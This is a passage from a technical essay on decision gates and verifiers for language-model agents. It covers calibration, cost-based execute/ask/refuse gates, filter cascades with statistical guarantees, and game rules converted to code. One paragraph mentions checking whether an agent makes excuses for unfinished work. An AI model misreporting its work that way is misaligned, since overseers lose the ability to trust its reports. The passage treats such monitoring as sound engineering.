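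The formula also requires the probability to be calibrated, which means that yes is right in about 90% of the cases to which the model gives a probability of 0.9. Suppose wrongly opening the gate has a loss of 9 and wrongly refusing has a loss of 1, which puts the threshold at 0.9. If the model gives 0.95 to a group of cases in which yes is right only 80% of the time, the gate opens for all of them, with an average loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. Refusing them all would have had an average loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

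This kind of overconfidence is common. In *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared small models' probabilities for "True" with how often a larger model agreed, using ten sets of documents. The probabilities were often higher than the rate of agreement, by an amount that depended on the documents. They conclude that a developer has to set new thresholds for each task.

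To calibrate a gate, a developer runs the model on labelled cases like the ones the gate will meet, records each probability alongside the right answer, and fits a correction. Temperature scaling uses a single number *T*:

*p′* = σ(ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *T*)

The developer chooses the *T* that makes the recorded right answers most probable. If *T* is 2, a raw 0.95 becomes 0.81, which is below the threshold of 0.9. This correction always leaves 0.5 unchanged, so it can't remove a general lean towards yes or no. Platt scaling can, because it fits both a slope and an offset:

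*p′* = σ(*a* ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *b*)

A correction fitted in one setting may be wrong in another. If a calibrated model gives yes a probability of 0.9 on a test set with equal numbers of yes and no cases, the evidence favours yes by 9 to 1. Where yes is right in only one case in ten, the odds start at 1 to 9, so the same evidence raises the probability only to 0.5. Changing how the model answers can also invalidate the correction. For some of the models that Althoubi tested, answers given a higher probability were more likely to be right with reasoning off, but less likely to be right with reasoning on.

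### Gates that can ask or refuse

When neither opening nor refusing looks safe, the gate can ask a person or collect more information. Suppose asking has a penalty of 0.5 and the other penalties are still 9 and 1. The gate should open when *p* is above about 0.94, refuse when it is below 0.5, and ask in between. If the penalty for asking were above 0.9, asking would never be worthwhile, because the better of the other two choices never has an expected penalty above 0.9.

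Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, compared gates of this kind for robots that receive instructions in words. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, impossible to carry out or unsafe, and the gate can execute it, ask about it or refuse. Derner assigned a cost to each combination:

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

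The gate takes the action with the lowest expected loss, given a probability for each of the four conditions. If an instruction could only be clear or unsafe, for example, the gate would execute it only when the probability of "clear" was above 18/19, or about 95%.

CATWAY, the gate that Derner proposes, gets these probabilities from eleven model calls. The model classifies the instruction in ten of them and rates its ambiguity, impossibility and risk from 0 to 1 in the other. A formula fitted on 432 labelled household instructions combines the results. CATWAY-Lite replaces the ten classifications with one call in which the model states its own probabilities.

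Two of the simpler gates in the comparison use only the ten classifications. One uses each condition's share of the votes, slightly adjusted, as its probability. The other uses conformal sets, which are lists of possible answers. Labelled cases determine how many votes a condition needs to stay on the list, so that the list contains the right answer in, say, 90% of cases. The gate acts if one condition remains. If several remain, it asks, unless they all call for refusal. The 90% holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones, and it covers lists of all lengths together, so it doesn't mean that 90% of the one-item lists are right.

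Another gate is a cascade of yes-or-no questions that check in turn whether the instruction is unsafe, impossible or ambiguous. This design is the closest to the rules in WALL-E. Derner tested all the gates with Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a short reasoning step. The table shows the average cost per instruction over these six setups for household instructions, instructions for two new kinds of robot, and a smart-home test by other researchers. The last column counts unsafe instructions executed on the gate's first decision, out of 852.

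| Gate | Calls | Household | New robots | Smart home | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model what to do | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 | 1 |
| Same, with the costs in the prompt | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 | 4 |
| Yes-or-no cascade | 3 | 0.477 | 0.397 | 0.313 | 5 |
| Ten-sample vote | 10 | 0.372 | 0.117 | 0.242 | 0 |
| Conformal sets | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0 |
| CATWAY-Lite | 2 | 0.325 | 0.073 | 0.126 | 1 |
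| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 | 0 |

The yes-or-no cascade cost more than every other gate on the new robots, including a prompt that asked the model what to do. One likely reason is that the model must correctly answer no three times in a row when an instruction is clear, and the code can't tell a doubtful answer from a confident one.

The ten-sample vote failed for a different reason. On the household instructions used for fitting, all ten votes agreed in 74% to 98% of cases, depending on the setup. Because a unanimous vote can still be wrong, the gate reserves a little probability for the other conditions, and Derner fitted that amount on the household data. For Claude Haiku and Gemma without reasoning, the amount was just large enough to give asking a lower expected cost than executing, even after a unanimous vote for "clear", so their gates never executed a clear instruction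 without asking first. In the smart-home test this raised their cost to 0.49, although all of those unanimous votes were correct. A slightly lower fitted value would have reduced Gemma's cost to 0.106. When nearly every vote is unanimous, a threshold on the vote share can only let all of the unanimous cases through or none of them, while CATWAY's graded ratings let the gate distinguish between them.

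CATWAY's advantage was clearest on household instructions, the kind it was fitted on. It asked about 29% of them and executed 72% of the clear ones, while the direct prompt asked about 23% and executed 92%. Elsewhere CATWAY did not differ significantly from conformal sets, and for four of the six setups it did not differ significantly from the prompt that states the costs, which takes one call instead of CATWAY's eleven. The observed rate of unsafe executions was zero, but with 142 unsafe instructions per setup, the true rate could be as high as 2.1%. CATWAY came from 120 candidate designs that Derner defined after seeing test results, and no robot carried out any of the plans.

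### Database filters with a statistical guarantee

Database researchers have developed the most formal version of such a gate. A user might want to find every customer review that mentions a billing problem, which requires asking a model a yes-or-no question about each review. Using a large model for all of them would be expensive. *Semantic Operators* (2024) describes LOTUS, a system that first runs a small model and compares its probability of "True" with two thresholds. LOTUS accepts records above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to the large model.

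LOTUS sets the thresholds by running both models on a sample. The user chooses targets for precision (the share of passed records that should have passed) and recall (of the records that should pass, the share that do), and an acceptable chance of missing them. On one fact-checking task, this made the program 1.7 times faster and kept 99.8% of its accuracy.

The guarantee depends on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely large samples. In *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025) found cases where the underlying method missed its target more than 75% of the time, although the user had allowed it to miss only 10% of the time. Their system, BARGAIN, uses a test that is valid for small samples. They also prove that when few records deserve a yes, no method can guarantee to find a set share of them and still reliably keep out most of the others, which matters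 for any gate where yes is rarely right.

Hou and colleagues later compared such systems on ten tasks. The target was 95% accuracy, which a system could miss in at most 5% of runs. LOTUS, which they adapted to this kind of target, met it in 98.2% of runs overall, but its failures were concentrated on a set of long legal documents. BARGAIN met the target in at least 95% of runs on every task, but it sent more records to the large model. ScaleDoc did so on only four of the ten tasks.

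In all these systems, "accuracy" means agreement with the large model. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes it as standard practice in the field to treat that model's answers as the ground truth. If a filter agrees with the large model on at least 90% of records and the large model is wrong on 6%, the filter is guaranteed to be right on only 84%. The choice of large model also matters more than overall agreement suggests. In *SemReuse* (2026), any two models gave the same answer on 92% to 97% of records, but when at least one of them answered yes, both did so only 49% to 70% of the time.

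*CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) sets out the remaining assumptions. The records must form a fixed collection, the calibration sample must be random, and the developer must choose the models and candidate thresholds before seeing the sample's labels. A new collection needs a new sample. Meeting a target for overall accuracy also doesn't ensure accuracy on the rarer answer. In a search for the rare conversations that ended in a cancellation, the paper's filter was right on 90.7% of records but scored only 0.594 on a measure that gives yes and no equal weight.

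An agent's gate doesn't meet these conditions, because its questions arrive one at a time and depend on what the agent has already done. A developer can still copy the design by using a cheap model for easy cases and a stronger one for uncertain cases. The developer should choose the thresholds using cases with known answers, such as the results of actual mining attempts, so that the measured error rate includes the stronger model's mistakes.

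## Checking or replacing the answer with explicit code

Voting, thresholds and stronger judges all leave the decision to a model. When the relevant facts are on record, ordinary code can make the decision instead. WALL-E 2.0 offers a natural comparison, because two of its mining rules are nearly identical in English. One holds that mining stone fails without a wood pickaxe "or better", and the other that mining iron fails without a stone pickaxe "or better". The model that translated them into Python handled "or better" in two different ways. For stone, it wrote the loop of questions in `Rule_4_mine`. For iron, it wrote `Rule_2_mine`, which works like this:

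```
if action is "mine" and block is "iron":
    if the inventory has no stone_pickaxe, iron_pickaxe or diamond_pickaxe:
        report failure and suggest getting a stone pickaxe or better
in every other case:
    report success
```

Zhou and colleagues give one prompt for translating rules and don't explain the difference, so it may be chance.

### Replacing the question with a lookup

A list of names works for one material. To cover several, a programmer can record each tool's type and tier (its rank within the type), along with what each material requires:

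```python
TOOLS = {
    "wood_pickaxe":  ("pickaxe", 1),
    "stone_pickaxe": ("pickaxe", 2),
    "iron_pickaxe":  ("pickaxe", 3),
    "wood_sword":    ("sword", 1),
    "stone_sword":   ("sword", 2),
    "iron_sword":    ("sword", 3),
}
NEEDS = {
    "stone":   ("pickaxe", 1),
    "coal":    ("pickaxe", 1),
    "iron":    ("pickaxe", 2),
    "diamond": ("pickaxe", 3),
}

def can_mine(block, inventory):
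    if block not in NEEDS:
        return True
    needed_type, needed_tier = NEEDS[block]
    for item, count in inventory.items():
        if count > 0 and item in TOOLS:
            item_type, item_tier = TOOLS[item]
            if item_type == needed_type and item_tier >= needed_tier:
                return True
    return False
```

A stone pickaxe passes the check for stone, coal and iron but fails it for diamond. A sword always fails because its type doesn't match. *CODE-SHARP* (2026), a method that represents game skills as programs, uses an even shorter form, in which the agent's pickaxe is a single number. The agent can start mining stone when the number is at least 1, and making a stone pickaxe raises it to 2.

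Suppose the agent proposes to mine stone while carrying two saplings, three pieces of wood and a wood sword.

| Item | `Rule_4_mine` | Lookup |
|---|---|---|
| sapling | sends a question to the model | not a tool |
| wood | sends a question to the model | not a tool |
| wood sword | sends a question to the model | wrong type |
| Verdict | failure only if all three replies are right | failure |

The lookup returns the same verdict every time and makes no model calls. Captain Hook's guide gives a range of 2 to 10 seconds per call, so the three questions in `Rule_4_mine` would add 6 to 30 seconds to each such proposal.

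Storing the replies would remove most of that delay. The inventory can hold only 12 kinds of item (six materials, three pickaxes and three swords), so the loop can produce only 11 different questions. A program could send each question once, and a person could correct the answers within minutes. The rule would then also be a lookup, using a table that a model drafted.

An even simpler check may be enough for stone. The unmodified game's settings, as printed in *Mars*, list one `wood_pickaxe` as the requirement and no better tools. Read literally, they mean that a stone pickaxe alone would not work. The phrase "or better" may come from models' memory of Minecraft. In *SPRING* (2023), a language model playing the same game also stated that stone requires "a wood_pickaxe or better". The mistake is harmless in ordinary play, because an agent with a better pickaxe still has the wooden one. But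 the lookup above contains the mistake and will apply it every time.

### Mistakes that code repeats

`Rule_2_mine` has a similar flaw. Its list includes a diamond pickaxe, although the best pickaxe an agent can make in Mars is iron. The extra entry is harmless because no agent will ever carry that tool, but a missing entry would be worse. For example, if a developer reused the iron rule in Minecraft, it would block a player who carried only a netherite pickaxe, which was added in 2020 and is the best in the game. A model would probably get that case right without any change to the code.

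Another of the printed rules contains a more serious error. In English, the rule is that placing an item fails if the player lacks the required materials. The Python version, `Rule_2_place`, checks the inventory for the item itself. That works for stone and saplings, which the agent carries before placing them. But an agent in Mars places tables and furnaces directly, which uses up materials, so its inventory never contains a table. As printed, the function rejects every attempt to place a table and returns a suggestion to collect or craft one first, which is impossible. A model that gave wrong answers 5% of the time would do less damage here than this function.

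A missing record can also make a rule allow an action it should block. `Rule_8_make` checks whether the agent has the materials to make a tool, using requirements from the knowledge graph of recorded facts. If the tool has no entry, the function uses an empty list of requirements, which any inventory satisfies. A difference in spelling is enough to cause this. The prompt for building the graph has an example entry for a `wooden_sword`, but the game's name for it is `wood_sword`. If the graph kept the first spelling, the rule would let an agent with no materials try to make a sword. A safer function would return "unknown" when it finds no entry, and the program could then try the action or consult a model.

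Zhou and colleagues write that turning knowledge into code "makes the planning verifiable with formal guarantees". Code guarantees that the program applies a rule as written, but the rule itself may be false. The advantage of code is that its mistakes are easy to find and fix. For example, one attempt to place a table exposes the error in `Rule_2_place`, and changing a few lines corrects it permanently.

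### When the game changes its rules

The facts a language model has learned about tools are least reliable in Mars, a game that can change which tool each material requires. The game picks the tool at random from bare hands, a sapling and the three pickaxes. Four of the seven altered worlds that *Mars* describes for testing agents change these requirements.

| World | Tool for stone | Mining stone yields | Tool for iron |
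|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified game | wood pickaxe | stone | stone pickaxe |
| Altered tasks | none | diamond | stone pickaxe |
| Altered terrain and tasks | none | stone or wood | stone pickaxe |
| Altered survival and tasks | none | stone | stone pickaxe |
| All three altered | none | wood or stone | none |

In all four altered worlds, an agent can mine stone with its bare hands, but `Rule_4_mine` and the lookup would both block it from doing so. `Rule_2_mine` would still be correct about iron in three of the four worlds.

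In the world with altered tasks, the mistake could stop the agent from making any tool at all. Making a wood pickaxe there requires a table, a table requires two diamonds, and diamonds come only from mining stone. If a rule requires a wood pickaxe for mining stone, the agent needs a pickaxe to make its first one. Mars checks every new world for such loops by searching its tree of requirements, but a false rule inside the agent can still create one. In WALL-E 2.0, the agent could escape when it reaches the limit on attempts, because its last proposal then goes ahead. With `Rule_4_mine`, it could also escape if the model wrongly answered that a piece of wood is better than a wood pickaxe, an error the lookup would not make. The gate would then open and the agent would get its diamond.

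WALL-E 2.0 would probably not learn the stone rule in this world, because it derives rules from what happens in play. The danger comes from carrying a rule over from another world or writing it from memory.

Correcting the tiers wouldn't always be enough. In the world with altered survival and tasks, an agent needs a sapling to drink water, which a ranking of pickaxes can't represent. A more general record would name the item required for each material and rank items only when the evidence supports it.

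Such a record takes time to fill. Mars tested an agent that writes down rules it infers from play, and its library covered only about 28% of the world's true rules. Rules about materials and tools were the hardest for it to infer. Putting the correct rules in a simple agent's prompt raised its average reward from 1.5 to 4.9 in the world with altered survival and tasks. The same agent, also with the rules in its prompt, earned 7.9 in the unmodified game, so having the rules did not mean that the model always applied them.

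### Testing the rules against the record

WALL-E tests each rule by running it on recorded attempts and comparing its verdicts with what happened. In the 2024 version, Zhou and colleagues discard any rule that misjudges even one case. The 2025 version does the same, but counts only the cases to which a rule applies.

One successful table placement in the record should therefore have eliminated `Rule_2_place`. The rule is still among the learned rules, so either the record contained no such placement or the test missed it.

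Rejecting a rule after one mistake is a strict test when the record is long and a weak one when it is short. A rule that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making no errors in 20 independent cases (0.95²⁰). If its errors come from a model's unreliable replies, the test passes a faulty rule more than a third of the time. If they come from chance events in the game, the test usually discards a useful rule. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this second problem. For example, gathering resources at night in Mars often fails because of hostile creatures but sometimes succeeds, and their method can't represent such probabilities.

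The second step, pruning, chooses among the remaining rules. Let *D*(*r*) be the set of the world model's wrong predictions that rule *r* corrects. WALL-E 2.0 looks for a set *R* of at most *l* rules that maximises

|⋃ *D*(*r*)|, taken over all *r* in *R*

which is the number of wrong predictions that at least one chosen rule corrects. It builds the set one rule at a time, always adding the rule that corrects the most remaining errors. Suppose the world model made six wrong predictions. Rule A corrects the first four, rule B the third, fourth and fifth, and rule C the fifth and sixth. The program picks A, then C, and drops B because it has nothing left to correct.

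This procedure doesn't favor code that runs without a model or account for the cost of model calls. If `Rule_4_mine` and a lookup corrected the same predictions, they would tie, and the program would keep whichever it selected first. A developer who wants the cheaper and more repeatable version has to add a preference for it.

### How well the rules worked

Across the seven altered worlds, WALL-E 2.0 earned an average reward of 6.7, where each achievement is worth one point and changes in health add or subtract a tenth of a point. The best earlier agent based on a language model, Induction from Reflection, earned 5.5. It stores the rules it learns as English text in its prompts. DreamerV3, which trains a separate neural network for each world, earned 7.9 but needed a million steps of play, compared with 5,600 for WALL-E 2.0. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores through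 text commands, WALL-E 2.0 completed 98% of the tasks after four rounds of learning, while the 2024 version completed 95% after six.

Most of WALL-E 2.0's lead in the Mars average came from the three worlds that leave mining and crafting unchanged. There it averaged 10.0, and Induction from Reflection averaged 7.5. In the four worlds that change mining or crafting, the averages were 4.2 and 4.0, and this small difference could be chance because results varied a lot between the nine trials in each world. Almost three quarters of the overall lead came from one world, where cows shoot arrows. The evidence that WALL-E's rules help is therefore weakest in the worlds where an agent most needs to learn which tool to use.

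In a further set of experiments, Zhou and colleagues removed or moved parts of the system.

| Version | Average reward in Mars |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 3.6 |
| Agent and world model, no learned knowledge | 3.8 |
| Learned knowledge given to the agent only | 5.5 |
| Learned knowledge given to the world model only | 6.7 |
| Learned knowledge given to both | 6.3 |
| Action rules without the graphs of recorded facts | 5.1 |
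| Graphs without the action rules | 4.4 |
| At most one rule | 4.3 |
| At most three rules | 5.7 |

A world model without learned knowledge added almost nothing. This knowledge helped more when the world model used it to check proposals than when the agent received it as advice, which supports putting rules in a gate. Even one well-chosen rule raised the reward, but skipping the pruning step was worse than having no rules.

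None of these experiments isolates the effect of using a model's answer instead of a lookup. Every version with the full set of rules may include some that call a model, and Zhou and colleagues don't report separate results for those rules. A direct test would replace only the model's replies inside `Rule_4_mine` with the lookup and count the cases in which the verdict changes. In the unmodified game, the difference in reward would probably be small, because the replies matter only before the agent has made its first pickaxe.

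### Sound verifiers and the LLM-Modulo design

The case for explicit checks is stronger for whole plans, because one missing condition can make every later step fail. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general design in which a language model suggests plans and separate programs check them, so the model never makes the final decision about whether a plan is correct.

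The design uses hard critics to test whether a plan is correct, for example whether each action's conditions hold and whether there are enough materials, and soft critics to assess qualities such as style or fit with a user's preferences. If any hard critic rejects the plan, a controller combines the feedback into a new prompt and the model tries again. The feedback can be a bare "try again", the first error or a list of all errors. Language models can serve as soft critics, translate plans into the format a critic needs, and help write the critics. A human expert reviews the formal description of the task once and doesn't have to supervise each plan.

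If the hard critics are sound verifiers, the system is sound too, because they reject every invalid plan. It may still fail to find a valid one. With a verifier and up to 15 rounds of feedback, every plan the system returned was correct. The model solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of a set of delivery problems, but only about 10% of the disguised Blocksworld problems, where it rarely suggested anything close to a valid plan.

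Kambhampati and colleagues also describe a harder and less formal task, planning trips under a budget and other constraints. The best prompting methods for GPT-3.5 Turbo had solved 0.7% of the problems. Automated critics raised the success rate about sixfold within ten rounds, but the system still failed on most trips.

These results come from old models, and the broader claim in the title looks weaker now. As described earlier, Gemini later came close to the score of a sound verifier when it checked its own Blocksworld plans with detailed instructions. But the argument for a verifier no longer depends on models being poor judges, because a verifier's guarantee covers every plan, while a model's high score is an average and is weak evidence about an unusual plan. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) made this argument about o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which on its own still offered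 a plan for most of the unsolvable problems. When the researchers paired reasoning models with external verifiers, the models seemed to use the feedback better than earlier ones had.

The guarantee also depends on the formal description of the task being correct. Given enough trees, a sound verifier for the unmodified game would accept the plan "chop a tree by hand, place a table, make a wood pickaxe, mine stone". In the Mars world with altered tasks, chopping a tree requires an iron pickaxe, so the same plan fails at the first step.

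### Letting a model write the checker

A programmer used to have to write a new checker for every task, but a model can now do much of this work in advance. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write code that checks whether a move is legal in a text-based game. They did this because illegal moves had caused 78% of the same model's losses in a chess competition between models.

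For each game, the model writes two functions, one that proposes a move and one that checks whether a move is legal. A program plays the game with this code until a move is illegal or the code crashes, then returns up to five failures to the model, which revises the code. The program keeps several versions and chooses which to develop further, favouring those with more legal moves but sometimes choosing others. Lou and colleagues removed the lists of available moves that some games normally display, so the model had to infer the rules from feedback.

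The code needed an average of 14.5 rounds of revision, though chess took 64. In new test runs, every move was legal in all 145 games. The model proposed a move, and if the checker rejected it, the model received a warning and tried again. In 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with these checkers won 56% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%.

Despite the perfect test result, some moves were illegal during actual play in 7 of 16 one-player games. In one of them, a sliding-tile puzzle, 3.4% of moves were illegal. The test had covered about 10,000 moves per game without an error, which would normally put the error rate below about 0.03%. One likely explanation is that the code itself proposed the test moves, while a language model proposes stranger moves that weren't in the test. A developer should therefore test a checker on proposals from the agent that will use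 it.

The method also doesn't address false noes. Lou and colleagues describe how the model revises the code after an illegal move, but not after the checker rejects a legal one. A checker that allowed only one legal move per turn could score 100% for legality. The good results in play suggest that the checkers weren't that strict, but the legality scores alone can't show that.

In a further experiment, the code chose the moves itself, without calling a model. Across the 16 one-player games it earned an average reward of 0.870, slightly above the 0.844 of GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. Running the code cost almost nothing, while the experiments with GPT-5.2 at two settings cost about $640. However, GPT-5.2 did better in five games and the code in only three. The code's average was higher because it won those three by large margins, such as 0.597 to 0.183 in the sliding-tile puzzle.

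Model-written code can also contain the model's guesses. The Minesweeper program assumes that the board has ten mines, with a comment describing this as a common setup. The number affects only some of the program's guesses during play, but it is the same kind of mistake as the diamond pickaxe. The model filled a gap with something usually true, and the code used it as a fact.

Regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken anything that worked, reduce this risk. In *Self-Harness* (2026), an agent revises the program that surrounds its model, and the system accepts a change only after such tests. Success rates rose for all three models on all three benchmarks, including on tasks the agent hadn't used for its revisions.

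### Where explicit checks fall short

Explicit checks can reject a correct answer because of its format, a problem Hua and colleagues found in benchmark scoring. A check for `stone_pickaxe` may reject "stone pickaxe", and a check for 0.5 may reject 1/2.

A model can first translate the answer into the form the checker accepts, as in the LLM-Modulo design. Models did this reliably in the travel-planning study. But a translation error can make the checker approve a different plan from the one the agent will carry out, so the agent should carry out the translated version.

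Other questions can't be answered with a formula. Whether an agent is making excuses for unfinished work, as in the Captain Hook example, depends on the meaning of a message and its context. A search for phrases such as "out of scope" would miss some excuses and flag some honest explanations. A programmer can sometimes replace part of such a question with something countable, as the travel planner did with its critic for the diversity of attractions. But a plan can satisfy a rule about diversity and still make for a bad holiday, so the countable part shouldn't replace the whole judgement.

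Code also takes time to write and maintain, so a question that comes up twice a year may not justify a new function. The pickaxe question comes up more often, whenever an agent without a wood pickaxe tries to mine stone.

### Choosing a method for each question

A developer can go through the options in this order and stop at the first one that fits.

1. **Compute the answer if the facts are on record.** For mining, the facts are the agent's inventory and the requirement for the material in this particular world. The program should treat a missing entry as unknown. It should also note where each fact came from, so that a requirement observed in play can replace one remembered from Minecraft.

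2. **Try the action if a failure is cheap and reversible.** A swing at a rock costs one step. In the unmodified game, a wood pickaxe takes at least five actions, which are collecting three pieces of wood, placing a table and crafting the tool. If *p* is the chance that bare hands will work, trying first takes an average of *p* + 7(1 − *p*) actions to get the stone, and making the pickaxe first takes 6. Trying first is quicker whenever *p* is above 1/6, ignoring walking and the pickaxe's other uses. Bare hands work in four of the seven altered Mars worlds. The program should record the result, so that the next such question needs no trial.

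3. **Ask the model for the missing fact and let code compare it.** This suits actions that are too risky to try. Before an agent runs a command that deletes files, a model could list the folders that the command affects, and code could compare them with a list of protected ones. If the code can't read the list, it should block the command. The experiments by Li, Krishnan and Padman, described earlier, support this division of labour.

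4. **Ask for a verdict only when none of these works.** This leaves questions such as whether an agent is making excuses. The prompt should state the purpose and allow "unknown", and the developer should measure false yeses and false noes separately on real cases. If the verdicts keep turning on the same few facts, the developer can start recording those facts and move the question to the first option.
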